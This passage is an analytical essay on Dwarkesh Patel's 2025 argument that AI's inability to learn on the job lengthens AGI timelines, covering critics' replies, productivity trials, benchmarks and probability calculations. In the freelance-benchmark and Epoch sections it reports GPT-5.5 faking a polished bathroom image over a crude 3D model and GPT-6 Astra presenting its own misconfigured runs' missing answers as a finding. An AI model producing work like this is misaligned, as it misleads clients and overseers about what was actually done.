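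Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), with a bit of reinforcement learning mixed in, would solve Patel's problems with automating podcast work. In his view, developers just hadn't turned this into an easy product.

Experiments with literary style support him on the writing tasks. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing compared imitations of well-known authors by human writers and by GPT-4o. With only a prompt, GPT-4o wrote safe, rather polite prose. After the researchers fine-tuned it on an author's complete works, the readers often switched to preferring the AI's imitations. They liked its ribald imitation of Tony Tulathimutte and its humorous use of Junot Díaz's Spanish slang.

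In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning took an average of 583 times as many tokens as prompting. Customers could fine-tune only one of the study's three leading models, GPT-4o, through its programming interface.

Patel probably had suitable data for fine-tuning a model on transcripts, since he could pair each interview's automatic transcript with his editor's version. Clips would be harder. With one interview every two weeks and, say, ten clips from each, he would have 260 examples a year, and the number of people who watch a clip depends on much besides the choice of passage. Poor sample efficiency hurts most when examples are this few and this noisy. A fine-tuned model would also reflect only the taste he had when it was trained. If the show changed, an editor would notice, but someone would have to retrain the model.

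More broadly, Greenblatt doubted that learning on the job was usually the main obstacle. AI agents in mid-2025 couldn't match three hours of a software engineer's work, which he blamed on their being bad at acting independently or just confused. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people, because computing power and enormous amounts of practice would make up the difference.

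He backed this up with a calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If an AI could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with no more computing than a brain uses, one such run would make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concluded that AI would either go on learning less from each example or need far more computing to learn as much. Human-like learning might therefore arrive too late to serve as a warning that AI was about to transform research.

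### Mowshowitz: more work on the tools

Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage. He granted that continual learning was unsolved, but he thought much of Patel's trouble was a "Skill Issue", a phrase gamers use about players who blame the game. He said that even someone stuck with one model could give it a memory, fine-tune it now and then, or train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to one purpose without changing its original weights.

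His reply is strongest on the essay that Patel wrote paragraph by paragraph. If a few corrected paragraphs were enough to teach the model Patel's style, he could save a collection of them and begin every session with it. A two-hour interview is roughly 25,000 tokens, so the automatic and edited transcripts together take about 50,000. A model that accepts a million tokens could read twenty such pairs, about nine months of the show, before starting on a new interview. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. It treats very long contexts as one possible route to continual learning, if better hardware and algorithms keep them from being too slow or expensive.

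More examples don't always help, though. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model imitated authors from up to twenty excerpts of their writing, and its performance peaked at five. The researchers suspected that further excerpts added little about the style and might make the prompt too long for the model to handle well. Those excerpts were finished prose, whereas Mowshowitz was suggesting examples that included both the model's bad draft and Patel's replacement. Adding more examples of that kind might keep helping for longer.

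For the optimizations that Claude Code kept undoing, Mowshowitz proposed adding a comment in the code to explain what each one was for and why to keep it. He didn't yet know whether this worked but thought it should. It avoids the weakness of compaction because the comment stays in the program file, where Claude Code will see it when it changes that part. Someone still has to recognize that the reason is worth recording and be able to state it, which is easy enough for an optimization but much harder for what a good editor hears in a conversation.

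Mowshowitz wasn't convinced by the saxophone analogy either. He argued that a model's user can send in exactly the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary, with tools and millions of tokens of notes. With enough work, he was confident he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He may well be right, but he would still be the one listening to the mistakes and working out what to change. Patel was complaining that he had to do this for the models, while his editors did it for themselves.

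Mowshowitz also thought that Patel had underestimated how much it takes to train people. Many employees aren't worth their pay for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money. Patel's hundred hours come to two and a half working weeks, which he divided among several tools. Patel had made much the same point in May, when he told Douglas and Bricken that people spend weeks giving feedback to a new employee but give up on a model within minutes. Mowshowitz didn't blame him for stopping there, because he thought models were improving so fast that more work wasn't yet a good use of Patel's time.

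### Whether written notes can replace learning

Other readers disagreed about how much the missing ability mattered. Nathan Lambert argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel described it made no difference to the path AI was on, and that solving it would produce a new type of AI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that by August 2025 Amodei was saying Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning might be less of an obstacle. But Mowshowitz quoted Herbie Bradley as saying that most researchers he knew considered it a big problem to solve before AGI. Andrew Lampinen wrote in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that people increasingly saw it as one of the areas where humans were furthest ahead of AI.

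Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave considerable weight to long timelines but didn't think models' inability to learn was a good reason for them. It seemed to him like the sort of limitation that lasts until someone discovers a trick, as researchers had when they applied reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning. If so, the lack of a known solution was weak evidence that finding one would take until 2032.

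Douglas had told Patel in May that developers had so far explored only notes in the prompt, and that it was an open question whether these would be enough or whether the weights would have to change for each user. Notes were still a common approach a year later. The systems in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) include one that keeps the entire history of its work, one that rewrites a notepad at every step and one that updates a playbook after each task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this kind of memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

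Patel's company ended up using notes too. In a sponsor's message in September 2026, he said that his team's AI agent read the transcript of each rough cut, suggested edits using a file of his preferences, and sent him its best candidates for clips. An advertisement is a poor guide to how well the agent did this, but it does show a written file helping with a job at which he had rated AI 5 out of 10 the year before. Patel still had human editors, and in November he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

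## How much one user's trials show about AI progress

In his June 2025 essay, Patel uses his own trials of AI models to argue for longer timelines. He claims that the models did poorly at his podcast tasks, that they did so because they can't learn on the job, and that developers will take years to give them that ability. A reader could accept the first claim and still doubt the other two.

Patel's experience is good evidence that the tools did poorly. He knew what he wanted from a transcript or a clip, could compare the models' output with his editors' work, and would have saved money if the models had matched it. One person's score of 5 out of 10 is a rough measure, but nobody was better placed to judge whether a clip suited his show.

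The trials are weaker evidence about why the models fell short. Only the essay Patel wrote passage by passage pointed to a problem with memory. To show that the same problem spoiled the transcripts and clips, he would have had to supply the missing memory in some other way and see whether the work became good. Patel (2025) does not describe trying this, either by fine-tuning a model on his edited transcripts or by filling a prompt with past examples.

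The trials don't help predict how long continual learning will take to develop, because using a model doesn't show what researchers are about to invent. Patel's arguments about timing didn't depend on having used a language model at work. In June he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models. In December he compared it with in-context learning, which still had room to improve years after GPT-3, and suggested that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

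Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, also tried to automate his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models failed every task, but that Ho forecast they would complete at least some of them by the end of the decade. He expected this progress even though his tools did worse than Patel's.

### Did he use the tools badly?

Mowshowitz had already used the phrase "skill issue" about the essay. In August 2025, Daniel Miessler based his entire reply, *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* (Miessler, 2025), on that criticism. Miessler, who has published technical tutorials for nearly thirty years, objected less to Patel's dates than to his reasoning. He thought a hundred hours was far too little. Most of the AI enthusiasts he knew had spent that long with the tools every week or two for at least three years, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours each.

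Miessler also thought Patel was using the models poorly. If a model forgot Patel's preferences after every session, Miessler argued, Patel was probably using a chatbot in a browser and starting afresh each time, which Miessler called "Level 0 of the AI skill tree". Features such as Memory and Personalization already carried preferences from one session to the next. Miessler thought Patel lacked the skill to get the results his guests described, and so concluded that the guests were mistaken.

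The guess about the browser was at least partly wrong, since Patel also used Claude Code and had experimented with system prompts. The built-in memory features might not have satisfied him either, because a saved note that he likes short clips is another written instruction, and he had found those inadequate. Miessler's point about practice is harder to dismiss, because a beginner's failure with a tool shows only that the tool is hard for beginners.

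The best reply is that an expert would have done better, but a tool that needs expert set-up for each task is not yet a worker, however good its output. If a model can match Patel's editors only when an expert builds one system for transcripts and another for clips, then adjusts both whenever the show changes, the expert is doing much of what Patel wanted to hand over. Miessler himself agreed that AI could not yet fully replace a high-end video editor.

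But this reply doesn't justify the forecast, because an expert can build a good clip-finding system once and sell it to every podcaster. If Greenblatt was right that fine-tuning would make models good at Patel's tasks, they needed product development, which might take months, and Patel's disappointment wasn't evidence that a discovery was years away.

Practice doesn't make users' verdicts stable, either. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. His first verdict can't be put down to a lack of skill. Opinions also swing the other way. John Schulman told Patel in September 2026 that people are amazed by a new model and call it AGI, but after a month or so of use it starts to feel dumb. A user's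 opinion therefore depends on which model is current and how long the user has spent with it.

### How far should a disappointing trial move a forecast?

A calculation with invented numbers, which Patel did not use, illustrates how much such a trial might matter. Suppose a user at first thinks AGI is equally likely to be near, say within five years, or far. If it is near, he thinks there is a 60% chance that today's tools will do poorly on his tasks, because they may still be a generation or two too early. If it is far, he puts that chance at 90%.

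Now imagine 200 users in this position, 100 of them in worlds where AGI is near and 100 in worlds where it is far. The tools disappoint 60 of the first hundred and 90 of the second, or 150 people altogether. A disappointed user should therefore think the chance that AGI is near is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

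P(near | poor) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

The fall from 50% to 40% modestly lengthens his timeline. The size of the fall depends on how much more likely a disappointing result is if AGI is far off than if it is near. Someone who expects AI to master programming and research well before podcast editing would expect poor clips in either case. If they put the chance of poor clips at 85% with AGI near and 90% with AGI far off, their probability that AGI is near would fall only from 50% to 49%.

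To include Miessler's objection in the calculation, suppose there is a 50% chance that the user is so unskilled that he would get poor results from any tool. The chance of a disappointment then rises from 60% to 80% if AGI is near, and from 90% to 95% if it is far. A disappointment now lowers the probability that AGI is near to 46%, so the objection removes more than half, but not all, of the disappointment's effect.

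Patel tried three kinds of task, but together they deserve only a little more weight than one, because the results weren't independent. He tried similar models at about the same time, and a model that couldn't retain his taste would do poorly on all three. If the results had been independent, multiplying the chances would have brought the probability of "near" down to 23%.

Success would have been much more informative than failure. In the example, the tools do well for 40 users if AGI is near and for only 10 if it is far, so a user whose tools did well should raise his probability that AGI is near from 50% to 80%. Before starting, he should expect that the trial will probably lower his estimate slightly, with a smaller chance of raising it a lot. For the same reason, a later model that could do an editor's job ought to shorten Patel's timeline by more than the failures of 2025 lengthened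 it.

### Developers who felt faster while working slower

A randomized trial can check a user's impression against measured time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one run for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Domenic, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

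The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

This is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of AI, including Patel's. In the methods for a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) said the most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions. But the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, so if Patel made the same mistake, his tools were even less useful than he thought. His judgement was also easier, because he could read a finished transcript and decide whether he liked it, while the programmers had to imagine how long a task would have taken under other conditions.

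Becker and colleagues examined twenty possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they considered this analysis only suggestive. One reason resembles Patel's diagnosis. Programmers reported that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The other four were the size and complexity of the projects, the programmers' long familiarity with them, too much optimism about AI, and unreliable output (programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions). Continual learning might have helped with the unwritten knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the AI's code reliable.

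The trial also provides a little evidence on whether practice helps. The researchers found no clear improvement over a programmer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and programmers who had used it before slowed down about as much as newcomers. Miessler could fairly answer that 50 hours is too little practice to settle the question. Still, a few more weeks of practice would probably not have changed Patel's results much.

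METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original group finished 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the trial, starting from a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and finds effects from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

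These figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR may have made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR thought AI was likely speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

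If METR is right, a careful measurement from the spring of 2025 was out of date within a year. Patel's trials had the same limitation, because they showed how good the tools were at one moment, and a forecast depends on how fast they are improving. The programmers also seem to have benefited as agents such as Claude Code and Codex came into wider use, even though continual learning remained unsolved. Helping a programmer is easier than replacing one, but a tool can evidently become much more useful while still lacking an ability.

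### Freelance projects from start to finish

The best measurement for work closer to Patel's is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can complete entire freelance projects. Its 240 projects include animations, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and it passes if at least two of three human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

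When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. This suggests that Patel's low opinion of the tools four months earlier wasn't specific to podcast work. If anything, his rating was generous, though his 5 out of 10 was a score for quality, not the share of jobs a client would accept.

Agents often failed for more basic reasons than not knowing the client's taste. Evaluators found that 35.7% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. In one type of failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work. Greenblatt had also named self-verification as a weakness in his reply to Patel.

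The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while the other models in the comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The best score had grown about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticized its work as a demanding client would. This partly supports Miessler, since a user who asked a chatbot once and gave up would have seen much less of what the models could do. But the evaluators used the same general set-up for jewellery, architecture and animation, so they did most of the expert work only once. This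 weakens the reply that AI needs an expert for every task.

A model that passes 41.3% of the index's freelance projects can still be unable to edit Patel's videos, partly because the index leaves out work like his. Its designers excluded projects that require teamwork or interaction with the client, and made sure that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. Patel's complaint was about work for which nobody can write such a brief, and an editor has to learn over months what the host likes. A perfect score on the index would not show that AI could do that. Wiblin counts the gap between clean tasks and messy, real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

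The index also casts doubt on one of Patel's assumptions. He thought models should be good at his tasks because they were short and self-contained, so he took their failures as a bad sign for longer work. In the Center for AI Safety's results, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. A model that is mediocre at picking clips may therefore be excellent at work that looks much harder, including the research that would speed up AI progress.

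Patel's method of having a person judge whether the work is good enough is easier to defend. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the AI judge passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, while the humans had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could catch this only by opening the accompanying 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

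### Evidence on his own tasks since 2025

The most direct way to test Patel's argument would be to give his 2025 transcripts to a 2026 model, once with only a prompt and once after fine-tuning, and have him score the results without knowing which version produced them. If the model did well with only a prompt, general progress would have solved his problem. If it did well only after fine-tuning, the models had lacked knowledge of his preferences, as he thought, though developers would already have had a way to supply it. If both versions did badly, the problem would be something other than memory.

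The public evidence on how his team uses AI is much weaker than that. It comes from the September 2026 sponsor's message, in which Patel recommends Grok Bot, the agent that suggests edits and clips to his team, and calls it a "producer".

This sponsor copy includes no measure of quality, such as how many of the suggested clips Patel uses. Even if it is accurate, it describes a smaller job than the one he wanted to automate. The bot would save someone hours of searching even if he liked only two of every ten clips it proposed.

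Epoch AI has run something closer to a proper repeat, though with its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how their colleagues gave six models eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues judged the results by the standards they would apply to a person. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, not far above the mark Patel had given much weaker models for transcripts and clips. The two scales aren't comparable, but the frustration is similar, because much of the work is right and someone still has to finish it.

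A later round included Fable 5.2, which had passed on 41.3% of the freelance projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. One likely reason is that Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context itself, while the freelance projects supply it in the brief. That fits Patel's view that employees are valuable because of the context they have. The result doesn't show whether models need to learn continually, because a model can also miss context by failing to look for it. Better training in searching files and asking questions might fix that without changing how models learn after release.

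## The forecasts he gave in June 2025

Patel ended his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site with two forecasts at even odds. He chose 2028 for an AI that does his small business's taxes from start to finish, and 2032 for one that learns on the job as well as a person does. He gave no date for AGI itself.

### The terms of the two bets

To meet the 2028 milestone, an AI must find receipts on different websites, work out what is missing and email anyone who still owes an invoice. Then it must fill in the form and send it to the US Internal Revenue Service. It must do all this as well as a competent general manager could in a week. An AI that correctly fills in the form from documents someone else has gathered would not qualify.

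The 2032 milestone is an AI that learns as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar job. In Patel's example, an AI video editor would know his preferences, his channel and his audience as well after six months as a human editor would. An AI that learned accounting and law this well but not video editing would not meet the milestone. OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years before the forecast, and Patel thought another seven years was long enough for someone to find a way to give models this ability.

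He didn't say whether he meant the start or the end of each year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both replied to him, took him to mean the end.

### Why he bet against an earlier tax agent

Patel presented the 2028 date as a disagreement with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who he said expected reliable computer-use agents, able to do his taxes, by the end of 2026. They had been less definite in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Douglas was sure that by May 2026 an agent could apply three effects in Photoshop or book a flight, and that by the end of the year it could reliably handle receipts for company expense reports. When Patel asked about the whole tax job, Douglas said it would happen if someone at an AI company cared about it. "That's not a real prediction," Patel said. Douglas thought it would be enough for one person to work on it for a month, but he didn't promise that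 anyone would.

Patel's first reason for doubt was the length of the trials in reinforcement learning. An agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, while a computer can check a short mathematics answer in seconds. Developers can run thousands of copies of the agent at once, but they pay for every hour of each one. The agent also has to process images of the screen, which takes more computing power than processing text.

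He also pointed to a lack of data. The internet supplied an enormous amount of text for pretraining, but it has no comparable record of people clicking through software. He quoted Mechanize, an automation company he had invested in, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in digital form in 1980. He acknowledged that models might already have learned a lot from text about how software is laid out, or might write millions of practice programs for themselves.

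Even if one of those ideas worked, he expected it to take time, because simple ideas in AI had taken time before. Training a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple, but by his count OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first model trained to reason this way. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the preview of o1 in September 2024, so the gap was closer to eighteen months. Patel thought computer use was a much harder problem with much less data.

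Douglas had already answered part of this in May. He said using a computer was not fundamentally different from writing software, though it was slightly harder to set up as a task with clear feedback. He also said the images took up less room than Patel supposed. He thought agents were bad at computer use mainly because AI companies had focused on coding, which was more valuable and easier to improve. He added that researchers preferred to work on abilities they admired, and were more impressed by a model that beat them at competition mathematics than by one that built a better spreadsheet.

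In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz disputed the premise about long trials. He argued that a tax return consists of small jobs, such as finding an invoice or copying a figure into a box, and that a developer can train and check a model on each one. He also thought Patel had measured the wrong interval for o1. OpenAI took two years to have the idea, commit to it and carry it out, but about four months to go from an idea known to work to a finished model. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both of Patel's milestones.

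Breaking up the job makes training easier but leaves the agent with a long chain of steps to get right. Suppose a tax return takes 500 steps, and one uncorrected error spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish fewer than one return in a hundred without an error. At 99.9%, it would finish about 61 in a hundred. An agent that checks its work and repairs its mistakes can do far better.

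### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Patel based his 2028 forecast on an analogy with OpenAI's GPT models. He thought computer use in 2025 was at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph but had little practical use. Doing a small business's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4, and OpenAI had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, like those of GPT-3, but no agent that could handle a week-long project by itself.

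Four years from June 2025 is the middle of 2029, so he must have expected computer use to advance slightly faster than language had. He listed the lack of data, the rarer rewards and the unfamiliar actions as handicaps, but thought they might be offset by a base model that was already fairly smart and by far more computing power and researchers than OpenAI had in 2019.

The choice of starting point affects the forecast more than any of these adjustments. In the May interview, Patel had asked whether computer use might instead be where language models were in 2007, when Google researchers trained a simple word-prediction model on two trillion tokens. GPT-4 came sixteen years later, and the same wait would put the tax agent in 2041. Patel had no measurement favouring either comparison, so the analogy expressed his guess more than it supported it.

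### Computer use as the deadline falls due

By December 2026, agents are good at short computer tasks. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a working desktop, involving files, spreadsheets and creative software, and people complete 72.4% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August and 90.2% for the best agent system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organizes calendars. Furze (2026) used agents while preparing *Computer Using AI is Solved* and concluded that computer use was mostly solved. He recalled that two years earlier, Anthropic's version could work only inside a virtual computer with a few permitted programs.

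Longer tasks are harder. On OSWorld 2.0, a tougher successor to OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit, which is a poor guide for taxes because a business has to file a complete return. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, scores are much lower without partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring, in a run for which Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. An agent from the company Simular scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without, at a cost of $15.70 a task.

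Companies have also built agents for tax work. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* reports that its Tax AI system processed 7,000 returns for accounting firms during the 2026 season. The system drafted returns with up to 97% accuracy and cut preparation time by about a third. But the accountants uploaded the files and any notes about the client, then reviewed the draft, so people still did the gathering and checking that made Patel's milestone difficult. The search company Perplexity sells an agent that drafts federal returns but doesn't file them, and PYMNTS reported in April that its limits included complicated business returns.

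Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents on research questions about American corporate tax, which are legally harder than most small-business returns but don't require agents to track down receipts. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64%. Agents did best on calculation, where the top score was 87.97%, and no model scored above 74% on forms and filings. *TaxBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, will measure whether agents ask for missing information, which is much closer to what Patel had in mind. Its developers were still building it in July.

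In Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The same kind of mistake would be serious in a tax return, where an agent might fail to download a month of receipts and conclude that the client had spent nothing.

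With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Patel seems likely to be right that no agent will do the whole tax job by the deadline, but his reasons have held up less well. Long trials and scarce data didn't stop agents from passing the human score on short tasks within about a year, and agents are already much more useful than his comparison with GPT-3 implied. Douglas was right about the direction of progress and the simpler tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks done with a computer. He noted that in most real jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Likewise, using a computer is only part of getting an invoice out of a slow supplier.

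### "This decade or bust"

Patel thought AGI would probably come either by about 2030 or much later. AI had improved over the previous decade mainly because developers used more than four times as much computing power each year to train their leading models. Five more years at that rate would make training runs about a thousand times as large. He didn't believe this growth could continue past 2030, because the world would run short of chips, electricity and eventually money.

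In his May interview, he estimated that the world's total AI computing power was growing about two and a half times a year, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. At those rates, the largest run's share of the total would grow about tenfold in five years. If the largest run used 5% of the world's AI chips in 2025, the largest in 2030 would need more than half of them. He also thought chip factories might reach their limit around 2028, and new ones take years to build.

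Growth in computing power has not slowed yet. Dylan Patel, an analyst of the chip industry, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would each end the year with three to four times the computing power they had at its start. Together they were taking about 30% of all the capacity added that year. That share can grow only a little more than threefold before the two companies are taking all new capacity, and after that they can grow no faster than the industry.

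Slower growth in training compute would lower the yearly chance of AGI. If every tenfold increase in compute brought a 20% chance of AGI (an invented figure), fourfold growth a year would deliver a tenfold increase in about twenty months, and the chance of AGI in any one year would be nearly 13%. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years and the yearly chance would fall to 2.5%. Patel wrote that after 2030 the yearly probability "craters". He accepted that "bust" was catchier, but the probability would be lower, not zero. He thought that if AGI had not arrived by then, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

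Tamay Besiroglu had made a similar argument to Patel in April, counting how many more tenfold increases in computing power developers could afford. Patel assumed that after 2030 progress would have to come from better algorithms, and that researchers would already have found the easy improvements. Both arguments are weak if AI systems are doing the research by then, because algorithms could improve faster just as growth in computing power slows. In November 2026 Patel expected that to happen.

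### Why a 2032 median leaves room for 2028

Patel described AGI timelines as "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative, and its probability is concentrated in the early years, with a long tail over later ones.

He gave no numbers for the distribution, so this illustration assumes a median of seven years from June 2025, to match his 2032 date, and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithmic scale. One standard deviation then multiplies or divides the waiting time by about 2.7, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 2.6 and 19 years. The chance within three years is about 20%, because the natural logarithm of 3/7 is −0.85 and that share of a bell curve lies more than 0.85 standard deviations below its middle. By the same method, the chance within fifteen years is about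 78%, because the logarithm of 15/7 is 0.76.

| Years from June 2025 | Date | Chance that the milestone has arrived (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | mid-2028 | 20% |
| 5.5 | end of 2030 | 40% |
| 7 | mid-2032 | 50% |
| 10 | mid-2035 | 64% |
| 15 | mid-2040 | 78% |

This is why Patel could doubt that AGI was close and still call superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible". He wrote that it made a lot of sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's. His 2032 date was for AI that learns on the job, and superintelligence might take longer. But even with a median of ten years and the same spread, the chance of superintelligence within three years is 11%, a risk few people would ignore.

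The curve doesn't fully capture his compute argument, because Patel was predicting that the yearly chance of progress would fall sharply soon after 2030. In the illustration, the chance that the milestone arrives in the third year is about 9%, and in the sixteenth about 2%. Much of that drop occurs only because the milestone will probably have arrived before the sixteenth year. If it hasn't arrived before a given year, the chance that it arrives in that year declines gently, from 10% in the third year to about 8% in the sixteenth.

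A sharp decline in the yearly chance after 2030 would also have brought his own forecast forward. If the yearly chance of the 2032 milestone is constant until the end of 2030 and then falls to a fifth of that, the total chance must reach about 48% by the end of 2030 to reach 50% by the end of 2032. Someone whose median is 2032 should then think it almost as likely as not that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. Patel might have answered that learning on the job depends more on a new idea than on computing power, but then the compute limit would be weak evidence about when it will arrive.

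### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo, who had argued for *AI 2027* on the podcast two months earlier, wrote in the first comment under the essay that he and Patel had much the same view. His median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, a year later than his estimate when he wrote the scenario. That implied AI would be better than any human programmer by early 2028. He thought this ability roughly matched Patel's tax milestone, which Patel expected by the end of that year. He added that his AI programmer might need to handle projects lasting a month, while Patel's tax agent needed to handle only a week. But AI was progressing to longer tasks so quickly that he expected less than a year between the two milestones.

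They seriously disagreed about continual learning. Patel gave even odds that it would be solved by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI programmers to speed up the search for better algorithms and then automate the research altogether, so that an invention that seemed likely in 2032 would come in 2028 instead. He didn't claim to know how to solve continual learning or that it was easier than Patel thought.

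For Kokotajlo's date to be right, research that would normally take from the start of 2028 to the end of 2032 would have to fit into one year, which means an average of five times the normal speed. His team had guessed that AI programmers alone would speed up research fivefold and that full automation would speed it up 25-fold, which would make his date reasonable. If AI programmers only doubled the speed and full automation took several more years, continual learning would arrive around the middle of 2030, a year and a half after Kokotajlo's date and two and a half years before Patel's.

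Patel's essay had little to say against this. He discussed the possibility that AI would rapidly build its own successors only to say that a world without it could still see enormous change. Mowshowitz noticed the same gap, and wrote that if an AI could do Patel's taxes in 2028, then 2029 and 2030 would look pretty weird. (By November 2026, Patel reported, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.)

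### How many years did he move?

Patel never said what his timelines had been just before he built his tools. His only earlier forecast with both a date and a probability, from December 2023, was a 70% chance of AGI by 2040. That implies a median of about 2035 if the probability is spread evenly. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AIs able to learn any white-collar job would exist by 2032, which is no later than the earlier forecast. He thought such AIs would bring about an intelligence explosion "at minimum".

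The shorter estimate that he lengthened must have been an unpublished one he formed between the two essays. His guests' forecasts give some idea of how short it might have been. His date for AI doing taxes was two years later than the one he attributed to Douglas and Bricken, and less than a year later than Kokotajlo's. His date for continual learning was four years later than Kokotajlo's and about five years later than that of Douglas, who had said that models would start learning on the job within a year or two. But Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Patel had exaggerated the problem, also gave a median of roughly 2032 for when things would go crazy.

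A reasonable guess is that Patel's timelines lengthened by one to three years. The shift would be two to five years if he had fully shared his most optimistic guests' views before he built his tools, but he probably hadn't. He had challenged those guests on the podcast all spring, and in June he described his timelines as only "slightly longer" than those of many guests.

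## How his case developed from September to December 2025

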